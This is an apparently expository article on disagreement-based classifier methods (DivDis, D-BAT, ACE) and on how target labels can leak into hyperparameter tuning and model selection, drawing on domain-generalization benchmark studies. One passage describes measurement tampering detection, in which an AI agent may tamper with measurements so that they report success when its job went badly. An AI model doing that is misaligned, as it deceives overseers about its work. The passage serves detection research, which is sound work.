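# Hidden use of labeled target data in tuning and choosing diverse classifier heads

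## How disagreement-based methods work and where target labels can enter

A classifier is a program that assigns labels to inputs, such as animal names to photographs. It usually learns to do this from examples that people have labeled. Disagreement-based methods train several classifiers on the same labeled examples and also push them to give different answers on a second, unlabeled set of inputs. The aim is to find the different rules that all fit the labels, so that someone can then choose the rule the labelers had in mind.

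Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, illustrate the problem with an example about cows and camels. Every cow in the labeled photographs stands on grass and every camel stands on sand. One classifier could use the animal and another the background, and both would label every photograph correctly. They would disagree only on photographs such as one of a cow in the desert. The labels therefore give no reason to prefer the classifier that uses the animal, even though it is the intended one.

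Ordinary training yields a single classifier, which tends to rely on whichever feature is easiest to learn, a tendency called simplicity bias. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) measured an extreme case in *Agree to Disagree*. They joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or a truck, and in training the digit and the vehicle predicted the label equally well. When the digit became random at test time, the ordinary classifier scored 50.0%, the same as guessing between two classes, because it had learned the digit and nothing about the vehicle.

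### Terms

*Source data* are the labeled data used to train a classifier, here the cows on grass and camels on sand. *Target data* come from the distribution on which people will use the classifier, and here they would include cows on sand and camels on grass. A developer may well have target inputs without labels, because photographs are easy to collect, but someone has to look at each one to label it.

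*Underspecification* means that several classifiers fit the source data equally well but differ on target data. Lee and colleagues make this precise with a set of near-optimal classifiers, which contains every classifier under consideration whose expected loss on the source distribution is at most some small number ε. Any two members of the set predict almost the same labels on source data, including held-out source data. So a developer who tests a classifier on held-out cow and camel photographs from the source data cannot tell whether it relies on the animal or the background.

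A spurious correlation is a link between the label and an unintended feature that holds in the source data but fails in the target data. In a *complete spurious correlation*, the unintended feature predicts every source label, so source labels cannot distinguish it from the intended feature. A complete correlation has no exceptions in the source data. If the source photographs included a few cows on sand, the correlation would be incomplete, and a training method could give those exceptions extra weight. JTT and Group DRO do roughly this. JTT trains a second time with more weight on the examples that a first model got wrong, and Group DRO trains to improve performance on the worst-performing of several subgroups.

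*Worst-group accuracy* is accuracy on the subgroup where the classifier does worst, where each subgroup is a combination of label and spurious feature. The cow and camel problem has four subgroups. If the target data contain all four in equal numbers, a classifier that uses only the background is right on cows on grass and camels on sand and wrong on the rest, so its average accuracy is 50% and its worst-group accuracy is 0%. On a bird benchmark with a complete correlation between label and spurious feature, Lee and colleagues found that a classifier trained in the ordinary way averaged 60.5% on the target data but got only 7.0% on the worst group.

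The *mix rate* is the fraction of target inputs on which the candidate concepts give different answers. The term comes from Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. For two concepts $C_1$ and $C_2$ it is

$$r = P_T\big(C_1(x) \neq C_2(x)\big),$$

the probability that an input $x$ from the target distribution separates them. In the running example, $r$ is the share of target photographs that show a cow on sand or a camel on grass.

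Two quantities in the literature are easy to confuse with the mix rate. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses a "spurious ratio", the share of inputs on which an unintended classifier agrees with the true labels. With two concepts, this is one minus the mix rate. Lee and colleagues use "mix ratio" for a property of the source data, where 0 means a complete correlation and 1 means that the source data have the same distribution as the target data.

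### The three training objectives

A *head* is one of several classifiers trained together. Usually it is an output layer on top of a shared network, the backbone, but the word here also covers the members of an ensemble of separate networks. The *unlabeled set* consists of the target inputs, without labels, on which the heads learn to disagree. Benoit and colleagues write the common plan as one quantity to minimize:

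$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathcal{L}(h_i) + \frac{\alpha}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} A(h_i, h_j)$$

Here $K$ is the number of heads, $\mathcal{L}(h_i)$ is the error of head $i$ on the source labels, and $A(h_i, h_j)$ measures how much heads $i$ and $j$ agree on the unlabeled set. The fraction averages this agreement over all pairs of heads. The *diversity weight* α sets how much disagreement matters relative to fitting the source labels. At α = 0, each head is trained only to fit the source labels.

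An enormous number of classifiers fit the source data, and two networks with very different weights may behave identically. Lee and colleagues make the problem manageable by treating two classifiers as the same if they give the same answer on every input in the unlabeled set. Comparing two classifiers then only requires comparing two finite lists of predictions, but the method ignores differences that appear only on other inputs.

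#### DivDis

Lee and colleagues call their method DivDis. It trains all heads at the same time on a shared backbone and minimizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathcal{L}(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} I(\hat{y}_i, \hat{y}_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_{i=1}^{K} R(f_i).$$

The first term is the cross-entropy of each head $f_i$ on the source data, the standard penalty for giving the correct label a low probability. The second is the mutual information between the predictions $\hat{y}_i$ and $\hat{y}_j$ of two heads on the unlabeled set:

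$$I(\hat{y}_i, \hat{y}_j) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\hat{y}_i, \hat{y}_j) \,\|\, p(\hat{y}_i) \otimes p(\hat{y}_j)\big)$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions match and grows as they become more different. Here it compares the observed joint distribution of the two heads' predictions with the joint distribution they would have if the heads were statistically independent. The penalty is therefore zero when one head's prediction gives no information about the other's.

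For example, suppose an unlabeled set has equal numbers of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. An animal head and a background head produce each of the four pairs of answers a quarter of the time, so their answers are independent and their mutual information is zero. Two background heads always agree, and their mutual information is log 2, about 0.69. A contrary head that disagrees with the background head on every input also has mutual information of log 2 with it. Lee and colleagues wanted this result, because the contrary head still relies on the background rather than a new feature.

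Independence has a loophole, though. A head that fits the source labels but gives every target input the same label is independent of any other head. The third term closes it:

$$R(f_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\hat{y}_i) \,\|\, p(y)\big)$$

This term penalizes head $i$ when the frequencies of its predicted labels on the target inputs differ from $p(y)$, the label frequencies that the developer supplies. Lee and colleagues suggest using the label frequencies of the source data if the developer expects those of the target to be similar. They treat the term as optional, and some of their runs set λ2 to 0.

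#### D-BAT

D-BAT ("Diversity-By-disAgreement Training"), by Pagliardini and colleagues, is based on a worst-case argument. If some classifier is correct on both source and target data, then the target error of a first model $h_1$ equals its disagreement with that classifier on the target data. This error cannot exceed $h_1$'s disagreement with the classifier that disagrees with it most on the target data while still fitting the source data. Training a second model to be that classifier gives an estimate of how wrong $h_1$ could be, and an alternative in case $h_1$ is wrong.

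The procedure first trains $h_1$ in the ordinary way and freezes it. It then trains $h_2$ to minimize

$$\frac{1}{N}\Big(\sum_{(x,y)} \mathcal{L}(h_2(x), y) + \alpha \sum_{\tilde{x}} A_{\tilde{x}}(h_1, h_2)\Big),$$

where the first sum runs over labeled source examples and the second over inputs $\tilde{x}$ in the unlabeled set. The agreement penalty for two classes is

$$A_{\tilde{x}}(h_1, h_2) = -\log\big(p_1^{(0)} p_2^{(1)} + p_1^{(1)} p_2^{(0)}\big),$$

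with $p_1^{(0)}$ the probability that $h_1$ gives to class 0 on that input, and so on. The expression inside the logarithm is the chance that the two models give different labels if each draws its label at random from its own probabilities. If both models put 0.9 on "cow", that chance is 0.18 and the penalty is about 1.71. If $h_1$ puts 0.9 on "cow" and $h_2$ puts 0.9 on "camel", the chance is 0.82 and the penalty falls to about 0.20. With more than two classes, the method groups all classes other than one model's predicted class into a single "other" class and applies the same formula.

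Pagliardini and colleagues also tried training both models together, but found that this was unstable and tended to lose the simplest solution. They wanted to keep that solution because nobody knows in advance whether the simple feature is the misleading one. For an idealized problem with two binary features that both match the source label, they prove that if $h_1$ uses one feature and the features conflict on every unlabeled input, the best $h_2$ uses the other feature.

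Pagliardini and colleagues' criticism of DivDis also depends on that condition on the unlabeled set. They call mutual information the wrong measure of diversity, and they illustrate this with points in a square where the intended boundary is vertical and the first classifier's boundary is horizontal. Minimizing mutual information leads the second classifier to a diagonal boundary, while maximizing disagreement leads it to the vertical one. But they drew their unlabeled points only from the two quarters of the square where the horizontal and vertical rules conflict, which is a mix rate of 1. The unlabeled points of Lee and colleagues cover all four quarters, a mix rate of 0.5, and there the horizontal and vertical classifiers are independent. Benoit and colleagues later proved for this problem that D-BAT finds the intended boundary in the first situation and a one-model-at-a-time version of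 DivDis finds it in the second. Neither loss is wrong in general, but each assumes a particular mix rate.

#### ACE

Daniels and colleagues designed ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation) to make that assumption explicit and adjustable. Like DivDis, ACE trains its heads together on a shared backbone and fits all of them to the source labels. On the unlabeled set, it requires the heads to disagree on only some inputs.

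With two heads and two classes there are two ways to disagree, (0,1) and (1,0), which ACE calls disagreement groups. For each group $g$ the method computes how probable it is, given the heads' current predictions, that an input belongs to $g$. It then ranks the unlabeled inputs by this probability, keeps the top $k_g$, and trains the heads to be more confident in exactly that pair of answers on those inputs:

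$$\mathcal{L}_T = \sum_g \frac{\lambda_g}{k_g} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top } k_g} \sum_j \ell\big(c^g_j \mid x_i, \theta_j\big), \qquad k_g = \lfloor N_T \cdot \bar{r}_g \rfloor$$

In this formula, $c^g_j$ is the label that head $j$ should give in group $g$, $\theta_j$ are the weights of head $j$, and $\ell$ is the negative log-likelihood, the same kind of penalty as cross-entropy. $N_T$ is the number of unlabeled inputs, and $\bar{r}_g$ is an assumed lower bound on how often group $g$ occurs in the target data. $\lambda_g$ is ACE's diversity weight.

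The image experiments use 64 unlabeled images in each training step. If the assumed lower bound on the mix rate is 0.5, divided evenly between the two groups, 16 images push the heads towards (0,1), 16 push them towards (1,0), and the other 32 have no effect on the loss. With a bound of 0.1, each group has only 3 images. The method therefore starts from whatever small differences the heads happen to have and widens them on the images where they are largest. The bound rises from zero during training, so the early, unreliable rankings affect few images.

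Daniels and colleagues prove that the correct pair of concepts gets zero loss under ACE as long as no group's bound exceeds its true frequency. If the developer sets the bound too high, the top $k_g$ must include inputs on which the concepts agree, and the loss then penalizes the correct pair. They also prove that D-BAT gives the correct pair the lowest possible loss only at a mix rate of 1. DivDis does so only at the mix rate at which the two concepts are independent, which is 0.5 when each concept splits the target data evenly.

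### Benchmarks

The same few datasets recur in nearly all the experiments. "CC" in a name stands for complete correlation.

- Waterbirds consists of photographs of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto water or land backgrounds, with the type of bird as the label. Of the 4,795 training images, 240 break the link between bird and background, while the validation and test sets show each type of bird on each background half of the time.
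- Waterbirds-CC, which Lee and colleagues made, removes those exceptions from the source data, so that the background predicts every label.
- CelebA-CC uses portraits of celebrities and keeps only source images in which two attributes go together. Lee and colleagues built four versions, one of which has a slightly open mouth as the label and lipstick as the spurious feature, whereas Daniels and colleagues use hair color as the label and gender as the spurious feature. Scores under this one name can therefore belong to different tasks.
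- MultiNLI-CC consists of pairs of sentences, and the label states whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. In the source data, contradictions always contain a negation word such as "never" and the other pairs never do. Daniels and colleagues use a variant with two labels.
- MNIST-CIFAR joins a handwritten digit to a photograph, with zeros always next to cars and ones always next to trucks in the source data. The vehicle is the intended feature. Pagliardini and colleagues call their version M/C-Dominoes.
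- Camelyon17 asks whether a patch of lymph node tissue contains a tumor, and the target patches come from a hospital that is absent from the source data. Nobody planted a spurious feature in it; the shift comes from real differences between hospitals.

### Concept extrapolation and model splintering

Stuart Armstrong, one of the developers of ACE, came to these methods from AI safety. He uses *model splintering* for what happens when a concept that works in familiar situations becomes ambiguous in new ones. In the source photographs, "cow" and "animal on grass" pick out the same images, so confusing them causes no errors. In the target photographs they pick out different images, and a system that treated them as one concept has to follow one or the other. *Concept extrapolation* is the problem of extending the intended concept to the new situations. Daniels and colleagues define it as producing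 a classifier that reproduces a desired concept on the target distribution using only labeled source data and unlabeled target inputs.

Under a complete spurious correlation, the training data do not determine which concept is the desired one. ACE therefore aims only for a set of heads that each match one candidate concept, without identifying which head matches which concept. Daniels and colleagues expect a small number of target labels to determine this afterwards.

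In the earlier *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman re-created an old and probably untrue story about a tank detector that had learned the weather. They trained an image classifier on tanks photographed on bright days and forests photographed on dark days. It classified the training images perfectly but failed on images where tanks and brightness were less closely linked. Their algorithm used the unlabeled images to produce a second classifier, and they displayed the images on which the two classifiers differed most. Two images were enough for a person to see that one classifier used brightness and the other used tanks. They left the details of the algorithm to a later paper, so the post illustrates the approach but doesn't let readers check it.

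The safety interest is clearest in measurement tampering detection, a task on which Daniels and colleagues also tried ACE. A model learns to predict measurements of whether an AI agent has done its job. In the source data the measurements are always accurate, so "the job went well" and "all the measurements indicate success" pick out the same examples. In the target data an agent may have tampered with the measurements, so they can all indicate success even when the job went badly. A classifier that had learned "all the measurements indicate success" would mistake these cases for real successes.

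### Where target labels or equivalent knowledge can enter

None of the three objectives contains a target label. Each of them has settings, however, and whoever runs the method has to get the values from somewhere. *Source validation* chooses settings by performance on held-out source data. *Total validation loss* adds the held-out disagreement loss on unlabeled data to the held-out source loss, so it needs no target labels either. *Oracle selection* chooses settings, checkpoints or heads by performance on labeled target data. A developer may also simply know something about the target, such as its mix rate or which feature is the misleading one, and that knowledge can do some of the work of labels. There are seven places where either can come in:

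1. The diversity weight. Somebody has to set λ1, α or λ_g, and the published values cover a wide range. Lee and colleagues used a λ1 of 10 on most tasks and 1,000 on MultiNLI-CC, and the α of Pagliardini and colleagues ran from 1 down to one millionth. The best value can also change with the mix rate.
2. The label prior. DivDis needs the expected label frequencies $p(y)$ and the weight λ2. ACE needs a decision on how the disagreements divide between its groups. For measurement tampering, Daniels and colleagues kept only one group, because they knew that the agent never tampers when the outcome is good.
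3. The stopping time. D-BAT takes the number of training steps as an input. In a small DivDis experiment the two heads stayed nearly identical for about 100 steps and only then separated, so the moment of stopping affects which classifiers come out.
4. The number of heads. Most of the experiments use two, which suits a problem with one intended feature and one misleading feature. A developer who does not know how many features compete has to choose the number in some other way.
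5. The backbone. This covers the type of network, any earlier training it has had, and whether the heads share it. Daniels and colleagues put both heads on one pretrained network, while D-BAT trains a separate network for each. The choice affects which features are easy to learn.
6. The make-up of the unlabeled set. Its mix rate depends on where the inputs come from. Lee and colleagues took them from the benchmarks' target validation data, and Pagliardini and colleagues also tried images of categories that appear in neither the training data nor the test data. ACE's lower bound is an explicit assumption about this mix.
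7. The head choice. This means picking one trained head as the final classifier. Lee and colleagues usually ask for labels on a few target inputs, and Benoit and colleagues assume an oracle that always picks the best head. D-BAT's heads can also vote together as an ensemble, in which case nobody has to pick.

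## What domain generalization research found about model selection

Researchers in a neighboring field, domain generalization, also have to choose settings without target labels, and they have studied the problem for longer.

*Domain generalization* is the task of training a classifier on labeled data from several domains so that it works on a domain it was not trained on. A domain is data of one origin or style, such as X-rays from one hospital. In the PACS benchmark, for example, the same seven kinds of object appear as photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. An experimenter trains on three of these domains (the source data) and tests on the fourth (the target data).

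Domain generalization forbids any use of the target domain during training, including its unlabeled inputs. Unsupervised domain adaptation, a related task, permits unlabeled target inputs. DivDis, D-BAT and ACE train on such inputs, so they belong with domain adaptation.

*Model selection* means choosing an algorithm's settings, the checkpoint (a saved state of the network during training) and the type of network. In ordinary supervised learning, a developer can do this easily by holding out labeled examples from the distribution on which the model will be used. In domain generalization, the developer has no such examples.

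### Three selection rules

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, found that papers in the field used different selection rules. Some did not describe how they chose their settings, so readers could not rule out that the researchers had tuned on the test data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz thought the confusion came from treating selection as a detail of experimental design. They considered it part of the learning problem, because choosing a setting for an unseen domain requires an assumption about how that domain relates to the training domains. They compared three selection rules.

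- *Training-domain validation* holds out part of each training domain, pools the held-out parts and picks the model with the highest accuracy on them. This is source validation. It makes sense if the target data resemble the source data.
- *Leave-one-domain-out validation* trains several models with the same settings, and each model skips a different training domain. With three training domains there are three models, each trained on two domains and scored on the third. The experimenter picks the settings with the best average score and trains again on all three domains. This makes sense if the training domains and the target domain are all draws from one common population of domains.
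- *Test-domain validation* picks the model with the highest accuracy on labeled examples from the target domain. This is oracle selection.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept oracle selection as a valid way to benchmark an algorithm, but they report it for comparison. Without some limit on access it would be meaningless, since one could train on the target labels. They therefore evaluate each setting on the target labels only once, using the model from the end of training. Twenty settings take twenty queries, and training cannot be stopped early based on target accuracy. An oracle result can therefore be too low, because an earlier checkpoint might have been better. They also tried limiting the number of labeled target examples instead, but the results varied too much from run to run.

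Model selection is oracle selection when it uses labeled data from the test distribution. The Waterbirds validation set is balanced like the test set, so tuning on it is oracle selection, even if the researcher doesn't use the test set itself until the end.

### Plain training against specialized algorithms

To compare the rules, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a software testbed with seven image datasets. The first version covered nine algorithms and required training 45,900 networks. The conference version (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) covered fourteen algorithms and 58,000 models, and the averages below come from it. One of the fourteen is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which is plain training that pools all the source data and minimizes the average error. The other thirteen add something meant to help on unseen domains.

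For each algorithm and each target domain, they drew 20 random combinations of settings and trained a model with each. All three rules then chose among the same 20 models. They split every domain into 80% and 20%, using the larger part for training or final evaluation and the smaller part for selection. They repeated the study three times with new settings, new initial weights and new splits, so their error bars include chance variation from the search.

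The table gives accuracy in percent for plain training, CORAL and invariant risk minimization (IRM). CORAL matches the mean and covariance of the network's features across domains. IRM aims to learn features on which one final classifier is best in every training domain. The last two columns are for a single dataset, Colored MNIST.

| Selection rule | Plain training, seven datasets | CORAL, seven datasets | IRM, seven datasets | Plain training, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
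|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 66.6 | 67.5 | 65.4 | 51.5 | 52.0 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.2 | 65.0 | 62.0 | 36.7 | 40.3 |
| Test-domain (oracle) | 68.7 | 69.2 | 66.9 | 57.8 | 67.7 |

Under source validation, CORAL did best but beat plain training by only 0.9 points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that no algorithm beats plain training by more than one point under any of the rules. The one exception in their results is CORAL under leave-one-domain-out, which is 1.8 points ahead. They found no statistically significant improvement over plain training. Part of the reason is that most of the specialized algorithms behave like plain training at some settings, such as a penalty weight of zero, so a search can usually recover plain training.

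Plain training also beat the best earlier published results on average, but Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a larger network than some of the earlier papers had. Moving from an 18-layer to a 50-layer network added 3.7 points in their tests. They say their result does not refute the earlier work, and that negative claims like theirs hold only for the setting tested.

In the table, plain training scored 66.6% under source validation and 68.7% under oracle selection. That 2.1-point gain (the paper's text gives 2.3) is more than twice CORAL's lead under source validation. Mixup, an algorithm that trains on blends of images from different domains, scored 66.7% under source validation, 0.1 points above plain training. If a researcher had tuned Mixup on target labels and plain training on source labels, the paper would have reported 69.0% against 66.6%.

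Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend that anyone who proposes a domain generalization algorithm also specify a model selection method, and they consider the algorithm incomplete without one. They also recommend that researchers label oracle results as such and state a policy that limits access to the target domain. They think incomplete algorithms can still be useful as steps in a research program, and suggest evaluating them with oracle selection, as long as the results aren't compared with baselines tuned without an oracle.

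### Colored MNIST

The gap between the rules is largest on Colored MNIST, a synthetic benchmark of red and green handwritten digits in two classes. A quarter of the labels are flipped at random, so digit shape predicts the label 75% of the time in every domain. Color predicts the label 90% of the time in one domain and 80% in another. In the third domain the relation between color and label is reversed, so predicting the label from color as in the other two domains is right only 10% of the time.

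When the first two domains are used for training and the third for testing, a classifier that uses color is right about 85% of the time on the source data, and one that uses shape is right 75% of the time. Source validation therefore selects the color classifier, which scores 10% on the target, where guessing would score 50%.

In the 2020 version of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's study, plain training scored 10.0% on the reversed domain with source validation, and IRM scored 10.1%. Leave-one-domain-out validation did no better, with 10.0% for both methods, because color is a good predictor in both of the domains it can hold out. With oracle selection, plain training scored 30.0% and IRM 65.2%.

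So some of IRM's 20 settings produced a classifier that relied mostly on shape, which plain training did not, but only someone with target labels could tell which runs had done so. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) state the general finding that most of the gains domain generalization methods show on Colored MNIST vanish when the test environment plays no part in model selection.

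Zhang and colleagues set aside one labeled domain purely for selection because they wanted a rule that was more informative than source validation and more realistic than an oracle. In one of their experiments on intensive care data, they added a misleading feature, a copy of the label with some of its values flipped. The fraction flipped averaged 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 across the training domains, and was 0.5 in the validation domain and 0.9 in the target, so the validation domain lay between the training data and the target in two of the three cases. This imitates a developer who has some labels from a place closer to the deployment site. It is easy to arrange in a synthetic experiment, but a real developer would have to find such a place and know that it was closer, which already requires knowledge about the target.

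Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization*, propose an algorithm with its own selection rule and show that it does well under that rule. They first train a network to predict an example's domain given its label, so that it learns the feature whose relation to the label changes between domains. They then build a balanced validation set by pairing each held-out source example with one that has a different label but a matching representation in this network. For example, a cow on grass is paired with a camel on grass. A classifier that uses the background gets one of the two wrong, so it is no longer selected. They balance the training data the same way. Using no target data, they averaged 71.2% on Colored MNIST and scored 69.7% on the reversed domain, where the best possible score is 75%.

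However, their rule works only if the source data contains exceptions to the spurious correlation. When the correlation is complete, there are no camels on grass. The nearest available partner would be a camel on sand, and the balanced set would still not separate the two classifiers. The rule also needs at least two source domains, and most benchmarks for disagreement-based methods have only one. It therefore suits Colored MNIST but doesn't transfer to Waterbirds-CC.

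### Two effects of selecting on target labels

Selecting on target labels can raise a reported accuracy in two ways, and they need different remedies.

*Score inflation* happens when the same labels choose the model and measure it. Suppose that 20 settings all produce classifiers with a true target accuracy of 60%, and a researcher scores each one on 100 labeled target examples. The standard error of each score is

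$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{100}} \approx 0.049,$$

or 4.9 points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The best score will therefore be around 69%, which is 9 points too high, although the settings are all equally good. If the researcher scores the winner again on a fresh set of target labels, it gets 60% on average, and the inflation is gone. More labels also help: with 1,000 per setting the inflation is about 2.9 points, and with 10,000 it is about 0.9. The calculation treats the 20 scores as independent. In practice the classifiers see the same 100 examples and make many of the same mistakes, so the true figure is usually lower.

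*Selection gain* happens when a developer uses target labels to pick a model that really is better. Suppose instead that ten of the 20 settings produce a classifier that uses the background and has 50% target accuracy, while the other ten produce one that uses the animal and has 90%. All 20 are perfect on held-out source data. A developer with only source data can only pick at random, and will get 70% on average. A developer with 100 target labels will almost certainly pick an animal classifier and get 90%. That classifier will score 90% again on a fresh set of target labels, because that is its real accuracy.

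A fresh test split therefore does not remove selection gain. The 90% is accurate for that classifier but wrong for what the method achieves without target labels. The only remedies are to choose the classifier without target labels or to state that the method used them.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose models on 20% of the target domain and tested them on the other 80%, so luck in the selection split could not raise the final score. The DomainBed gains, 2.1 points for plain training and a jump from 10.1% to 65.2% for IRM, therefore came mostly from choosing better models.

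### Oracle rules in later benchmarks

*WOODS* (Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark of ten time series datasets, including brain recordings, sign language videos and smartphone sensor data. It follows the DomainBed search and adds a selection rule called *oracle train-domain validation*. The rule uses source accuracy to choose a checkpoint for each hyperparameter setting, then target accuracy to choose among the settings. This allows early stopping, which the DomainBed oracle forbids, without using target labels to decide when to stop.

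On five real-world datasets, oracle selection raised the average for plain training from 66.4% under source validation to 68.3%. It raised spectral decoupling, an algorithm that penalizes large outputs, from 66.2% to 68.8%, and IRM only from 62.6% to 63.2%. Spectral decoupling was therefore slightly behind plain training under source validation and slightly ahead under oracle selection. The differences are small next to the error bars, but they show that oracle selection does not raise every algorithm's average by the same amount, so it can change their ranking.

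WOODS also has three synthetic tasks modeled on Colored MNIST, with a misleading feature that reverses in the target domain. Under source validation, all nine algorithms averaged about 10% on them. With test-domain validation, plain training averaged 23.7%, IRM 54.1% and VREx, which penalizes differences in error between the training domains, 54.7%. IRM and VREx did significantly outperform plain training, as Gagnon-Audet and colleagues report, but guessing scores 50% on these tasks. On two of the three, both algorithms scored between 49.7% and 52.7%, so they may not have found the intended feature there. A model that had stopped using the misleading feature and learned nothing else would score about the same, and validation on target labels would still select it over a model that scores 10%.

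Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, measured leakage, which they define as the difference in target accuracy between oracle selection and selection on held-out source data (which they call i.i.d. selection). They split the six domains in each of two large datasets, DomainNet and NICO++, into two groups of three, trained on one group and tested on the other, then swapped the groups.

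Yu and colleagues expected leakage to shrink if one choice of settings had to serve several target domains, since fitting three domains at once is harder than fitting each separately. Leakage in the four experiments was 0.82, 0.07, 1.26 and 0.49 points with one target domain at a time, and fell to 0.53, 0.04, 0.72 and 0.10 points when one choice had to serve three. They therefore recommend testing every trained model on several target domains.

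Their oracle picks the setting with the highest test accuracy and reports that same number, so their leakage mixes selection gain with score inflation. The calculation above gives a rough idea of how much is inflation. NICO++ has 88,866 images, or about 15,000 per domain. If 20 independent settings all had a true accuracy of 75%, the best measured accuracy would be about 0.7 points too high. Luck could then account for about half of the 1.26-point gap and all of the 0.49-point gap. This is an upper estimate, because real settings share their test images. Leakage on these datasets is around a point or less, compared with 55 points for IRM on Colored MNIST. The difference depends on how similarly source and target accuracy rank the models. Target labels add little when the rankings roughly match, but they determine the result when a misleading feature makes the rankings differ.

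Yu and colleagues also point out that knowledge of the target can enter through the range of settings that the search covers. A researcher can first try many values on the target domain, narrow the range to those that work, and then run a search within it. Even if that final search uses only source validation, its range was chosen using target labels. A range can also be adjusted without target data. Yu and colleagues changed the range for one algorithm because its training loss would not fall, which can be seen from the source data alone.

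Information about the target domains can also enter through the starting network. Most studies start from a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Yu and colleagues froze such a network except for its last layer, which they trained on the source data, and it scored 67.9% on the unseen domains of the OfficeHome benchmark. When they trained the whole network on the same data, it scored 65.5%. They conclude that much of the target accuracy comes from ImageNet, which resembles several of the target domains, and they recommend starting from networks trained without labels. Under their revised protocol, the algorithm Fishr dropped from third place to eighth, and RSC rose from seventh to second. They changed both the starting network and the number of target domains, so it is unclear which change altered the ranking.

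They also extend the standard to methods for subgroup problems, where tuning on worst-group accuracy requires subgroup labels. They would count such tuning as oracle selection for any method that claims not to need those labels, a criticism relevant to methods such as JTT.

### How recent papers choose their settings

Papers from 2025 and 2026 still differ in how they select models, and some use only source data. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) evaluated each run every 100 steps and chose both the checkpoint and the settings by source accuracy alone. *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for the same kind of sensor data, relies mainly on source validation. It also reports oracle results but warns that oracle selection is not a valid benchmarking method.

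Other papers openly select models on the target domain. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) uses test-domain validation and compares it to consulting an oracle. It also stops training early based on source accuracy, which makes its procedure similar to the additional rule in WOODS.

*Moment Alignment* (2025) reports results for test-domain selection in its main text and for source validation in an appendix. It argues that test-domain selection is more realistic because practitioners are unlikely to deploy a model without checking it on at least a little target data. It also argues that, by the definition of distribution shift, nobody can expect a model chosen on source data to do well on the target.

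The argument has some force. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz remark that anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would do best to collect a small labeled set of cartoons. But a developer who has such a set can also train on it, so the method should be compared with other ways of using the same labels. A baseline that uses only source data is too easy to beat. The argument supports studying a different task, one with a few target labels, but does not justify calling the result domain generalization.

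*PEER pressure* (2025) is closer to the situation of DivDis, D-BAT and ACE because it deals with a single source domain, where leave-one-domain-out is impossible. The paper tunes its settings on the oracle test set, "following prior works". It also checks its method with held-out source images and with a simulated validation set made by altering source images, and reports that the method still beats the baselines. Such a check takes little work and shows how much of a result depends on the oracle.

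These papers are too few to show how common each practice is, but they show that test-domain selection continued after 2020 and that researchers who use it now often say so.

*When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (2026) adds a distinction between choosing a configuration and developing the rule that chooses it. Even if a rule uses only source data when applied, its designers used target labels if they tried several rules on a benchmark and kept the one that led to the best target accuracy. The researchers guarded against this by freezing their rule before they trained or tested anything on two further datasets, TerraIncognita and SVIRO. The same precaution would suit label-free rules for tuning disagreement-based methods.

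### Where the critique applies to disagreement-based methods

The recommendation to specify a selection method applies fully to diverse classifier heads, where it is needed more than in domain generalization. On most DomainBed datasets, source validation is an imperfect guide to target performance, but when a spurious correlation is complete, it cannot show which feature a classifier uses. A paper that gives a diversity weight without explaining where the value came from leaves readers with the doubt that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz described.

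DomainBed's limit of 20 queries to the target labels also matters more with diverse heads. A researcher who tries ten diversity weights, saves five checkpoints per run and scores both heads at each checkpoint makes 100 queries. In the example with 100 labels and a true accuracy of 60%, the best of 100 independent scores would be about 12 points too high. The real inflation would be smaller because heads and checkpoints from one run are far from independent. Reports should still state the number of queries as well as the number of labels.

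Here too, a fair comparison requires giving an ordinary classifier the same oracle, though it may gain little. It has no diversity weight to tune and no second head to choose, and there may be no setting that produces a classifier that uses the intended feature. If a disagreement-based method then wins, the result shows that the method produced a good head, as IRM's 65.2% on Colored MNIST shows that IRM could produce a good classifier. It does not show how to find that head without labels.

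Other parts of the critique do not apply here. The finding that plain training is hard to beat comes from benchmarks where the source labels give some reason to prefer the intended features, and Waterbirds-CC is designed to remove that reason. Leave-one-domain-out validation cannot be used when there is only one source domain.

Disagreement-based methods are also allowed to use unlabeled target data, which domain generalization forbids, so it would be a mistake to judge them as if they had claimed to work without it. They can use this data for selection too, by scoring settings on unlabeled target inputs. One selection idea that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz list from earlier papers is to choose by the algorithm's own loss, including its penalty term. Total validation loss applies this idea to disagreement.

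DivDis and ACE state that they need a few target labels to choose a head, so that use of labels is not hidden. This disclosure covers only head selection, however. If a paper reports the few labels used to choose the head, but the diversity weight was also chosen on a labeled target validation set, the paper understates the number of labels used.

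## Setting the weight on disagreement

Users of DivDis, D-BAT or ACE have to choose a diversity weight, and the source data are little help when a spurious correlation is complete. At a weight of zero, the heads train only on the source labels. In the cow and camel example, both heads would learn the background and label every held-out source photograph correctly, so a higher weight could not improve source accuracy.

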